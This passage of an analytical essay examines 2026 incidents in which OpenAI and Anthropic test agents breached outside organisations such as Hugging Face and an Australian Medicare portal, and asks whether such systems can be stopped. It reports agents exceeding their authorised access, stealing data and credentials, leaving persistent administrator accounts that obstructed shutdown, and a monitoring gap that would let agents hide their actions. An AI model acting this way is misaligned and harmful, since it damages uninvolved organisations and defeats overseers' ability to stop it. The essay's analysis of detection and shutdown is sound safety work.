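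OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and the staff on call decided the test run could continue. In early July, OpenAI took a damaged service offline and removed the agents' access, but the leaders handling that problem did not grasp the significance of what the other team had seen. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

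Stopping everything also took ten days from the alert. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July its staff had reported that all work using that family of models had ended, and on 25 July the company stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the family, which had been in light use.

Some effects outlasted the agents' access. The agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests. Inside OpenAI, agents from a different model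 used access keys that earlier agents had left behind, so stopping one run would not have removed the danger it created.

The failure was correctable and far from catastrophic, although nobody can undo the copying of private data. It did not stay local, because it affected Hugging Face, which had no part in the tests.

### How long other incidents went unnoticed

Hugging Face employs people to look for intruders. Other organisations learned much later, and sometimes only when the developer told them.

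In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If the portal's operators had not noticed the access themselves, they would have had no reason to check their records before then. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to report the access after learning of it, and this delay is harder to excuse than its delay in finding out.

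Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during security tests, in incidents dating back to April. The disclosure came a few weeks after a similar one by OpenAI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*. Anadolu Agency reported that one of Anthropic's models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had found these three cases itself but missed a fourth, which it disclosed in September, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

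OpenAI noticed its next widely reported incident much sooner. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got limited internet access and sent questions to another company's chatbot. A reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then added two independent layers of blocking and said it would not resume training that model. The reports describe no lasting damage.

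| Incident | Unauthorised access began | Who recognised it, and when | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from the victim's side | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | About 2 days |
| Hugging Face, from the developer's side | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI, August | 1 to 3 months |
| Anthropic's earliest case | April | Anthropic, by 30 July | At most 3 to 4 months |
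| OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI, the same day | Minutes, according to California's complaint |

The lags count from the first unauthorised access, since nobody has established when each victim first suffered harm.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, which would be much faster than nine days. But Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, or about 70 to 90 in an average half-hour. If an agent needs only a few dozen actions to do serious damage, an automatic stop has to work before a person has read the alert. An automatic halt at the futures exchange CME worked in 2010, but OpenAI's failed on 20 September.

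### Whether the agents worked against being stopped

OpenAI attributes the July intrusion to agents trying to complete their test tasks. If so, they were pursuing an assigned goal, like the robot sent for coffee, rather than acting from a drive to survive. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An agent that rarely gives up will keep looking for other ways to succeed until somebody stops it.

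The agents were harder to stop because they had created accounts that would outlast a single run. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts as well as end the agents' work. In separate controlled tests, some models interfered with attempts to shut them down.

Premise 7 therefore needs a broader test than whether a machine "wants" to survive. A system can obstruct a shutdown without ever considering it, by leaving behind working credentials or passing what it has learned to other agents. In the July case, OpenAI stopped the agents once it knew what was happening, and nothing suggests that they could have defeated a determined attempt to stop them.

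### Whether developers are willing to stop

OpenAI could have stopped one test run after the alert of 27 June with little disruption to its work. Its response to the later intrusion was much more disruptive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training runs on hold for longer, although smaller ones continued. In a post that August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

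The incident of 20 September led to a wider pause, in which OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI ended its September pause and resumed training on 1 October. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it said this was 11 days after the pause began. Before resuming, it used teams of AI agents to attack its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. It did not announce the restart until 23 October.

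A day before that announcement, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

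In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models require, and withdrew its pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this condition is that a pause by one careful company may simply let a less careful one overtake it. But the condition makes the decision depend on a rival's progress as well as on the danger, so two companies with equally dangerous models and no lead over each other would both continue.

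In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it interrupted particular work without having made a standing promise to do so.

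Like the aviation regulators after the first 737 MAX crash, the developers have so far tolerated a warning, then acted firmly when the danger became public. Their pauses lasted days or weeks and left most products running. GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers, and nobody has yet tested whether a developer would withdraw a model that hospitals or banks depend on. Outsiders have little power to force a withdrawal. The safety agreement that major AI companies signed at the White House is nonbinding, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

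### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could lock away the model behind the July intrusion because it controlled the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights and cannot recall them afterward.

The developer can delete the original file, change the licence or release a corrected version, but none of these steps affects copies on other people's computers, which run without contacting the developer. A court can order known users to stop, but nobody has a complete list of users. Some will have retrained the model to remove its safety measures, and others will have passed it on. The developer also can't see what the copies are doing, so it may never learn of a fault. It doesn't control every machine, as Waymo does, or have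 a list of customers, as Epic does, and the same is true when a model's weights are stolen.

Open weights also helped contain the July attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intruders' activity with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model running on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. No supplier could have switched GLM-5.2 off during the emergency, although the same lack of an off switch would be dangerous in a harmful model.

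Publishing a model's weights does not by itself cause a catastrophe, because the file does nothing until someone runs it. Each copy stops when its computer is shut down, but other copies can keep running. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of the models in the July incident, so developers need to find serious faults before they publish. They could first offer a new model through their own servers for several months, while they can still withdraw it.

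### Stopping an AI spread across many computers

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet by infecting computers everywhere. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast, and the July agents did nothing close to it, but in the scenario he describes, no single company would be able to shut the agents down.

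In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND examined three ways governments might respond. The most violent is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics over a wide area. The pulse would also damage electricity grids and everything that needs them, and another nuclear power might think it was under attack. Some protected computers would probably still survive.

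Governments could instead try to shut down the internet by disrupting the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or by physically disconnecting networks. Thousands of independent operators run those networks, and engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail. A shutdown would interrupt payments, deliveries and medical services, and hamper the people coordinating the response. An AI system already running on a local computer could continue without a connection.

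The remaining option is to use specialised AI software to destroy the rogue system or occupy the computing power it needs. LeCun suggested something similar in 2016, though not quite seriously. Such software would do less damage than a nuclear detonation if it worked, but it would also have to spread through other people's computers, and its makers might lose control of it. Vermeer found none of the options dependable. They also violate premise 3, because the stopped state would be dangerous for almost everyone.

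Incomplete removal may achieve little. Suppose a program has 10,000 copies, each copy makes another every week, and a clean-up removes 99 per cent of them. The remaining 100 would grow back to 10,000 in less than seven weeks. If only ten remained, the recovery would take a little over three weeks longer. In practice, owners would be repairing their computers, which would slow the spread. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008 and persisted on some for years, but did far less damage than people had feared.

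Governments would also have to be sure that an AI system was responsible. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, among others. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a technology contact suspected superintelligence was the cause. Investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. Wrongly blaming an AI system would be disastrous if the planned response were a nuclear detonation, much like a false alarm in the missile shield that Bundy opposed.

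### Two readings of the same incidents

A defender of the offline argument can point out that nobody died, that the developers stopped the agents they found, and that most of the damage was repairable. The July intrusion happened during tests with many safeguards switched off. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold by the company's own measurement. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout sees an advantage in finding such weaknesses during evaluations, before criminals exploit them widely.

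A critic can answer that the developers found some incidents late and may not have found them all. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California, which sued the company on 16 November, says OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also argues that the July attack was foreseeable. No court has tested these allegations, and losing control of an agent is not the same as a successful attack. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

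The harm in July stayed small partly because the agents were looking for test answers. OpenAI's ability to stop them cannot explain the result, since the attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it. Agents with a more destructive goal would have had the same nine days. The outcome is therefore reassuring about these agents, but it is much weaker evidence of how well a shutdown would limit the harm from worse ones.

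A complete list of incidents that showed when each one began, who noticed it and when the last affected system stopped would help to decide between the two readings. OpenAI and Anthropic may have much to add to such a list. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that they and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which may prove trivial. If the developers had caught nearly all the serious ones within hours, premise 1 would look much stronger.

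Independent searches could also help estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered. Ecologists count fish in a lake in much the same way. Suppose a developer finds 80 incidents in its records and outside researchers find 20. If 16 of those 20 are already on the developer's list, the developer has apparently found 80% of all incidents, so the total is about 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. If only five are on the list, the developer has apparently found 25%, and the estimate rises to 80 ÷ 0.25 = 320. The estimate would probably be too low, because both groups would tend to find the most conspicuous incidents.

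Developers could test premise 2 directly with unannounced drills. An outside evaluator would start a harmless agent that imitates forbidden behaviour, then measure how long staff took to notice it, stop every copy and cancel every credential it had created. If staff could reliably do this within minutes, including in some drills with the automatic stop disabled, that would be much better evidence than a company's statement that it had repaired the last fault.
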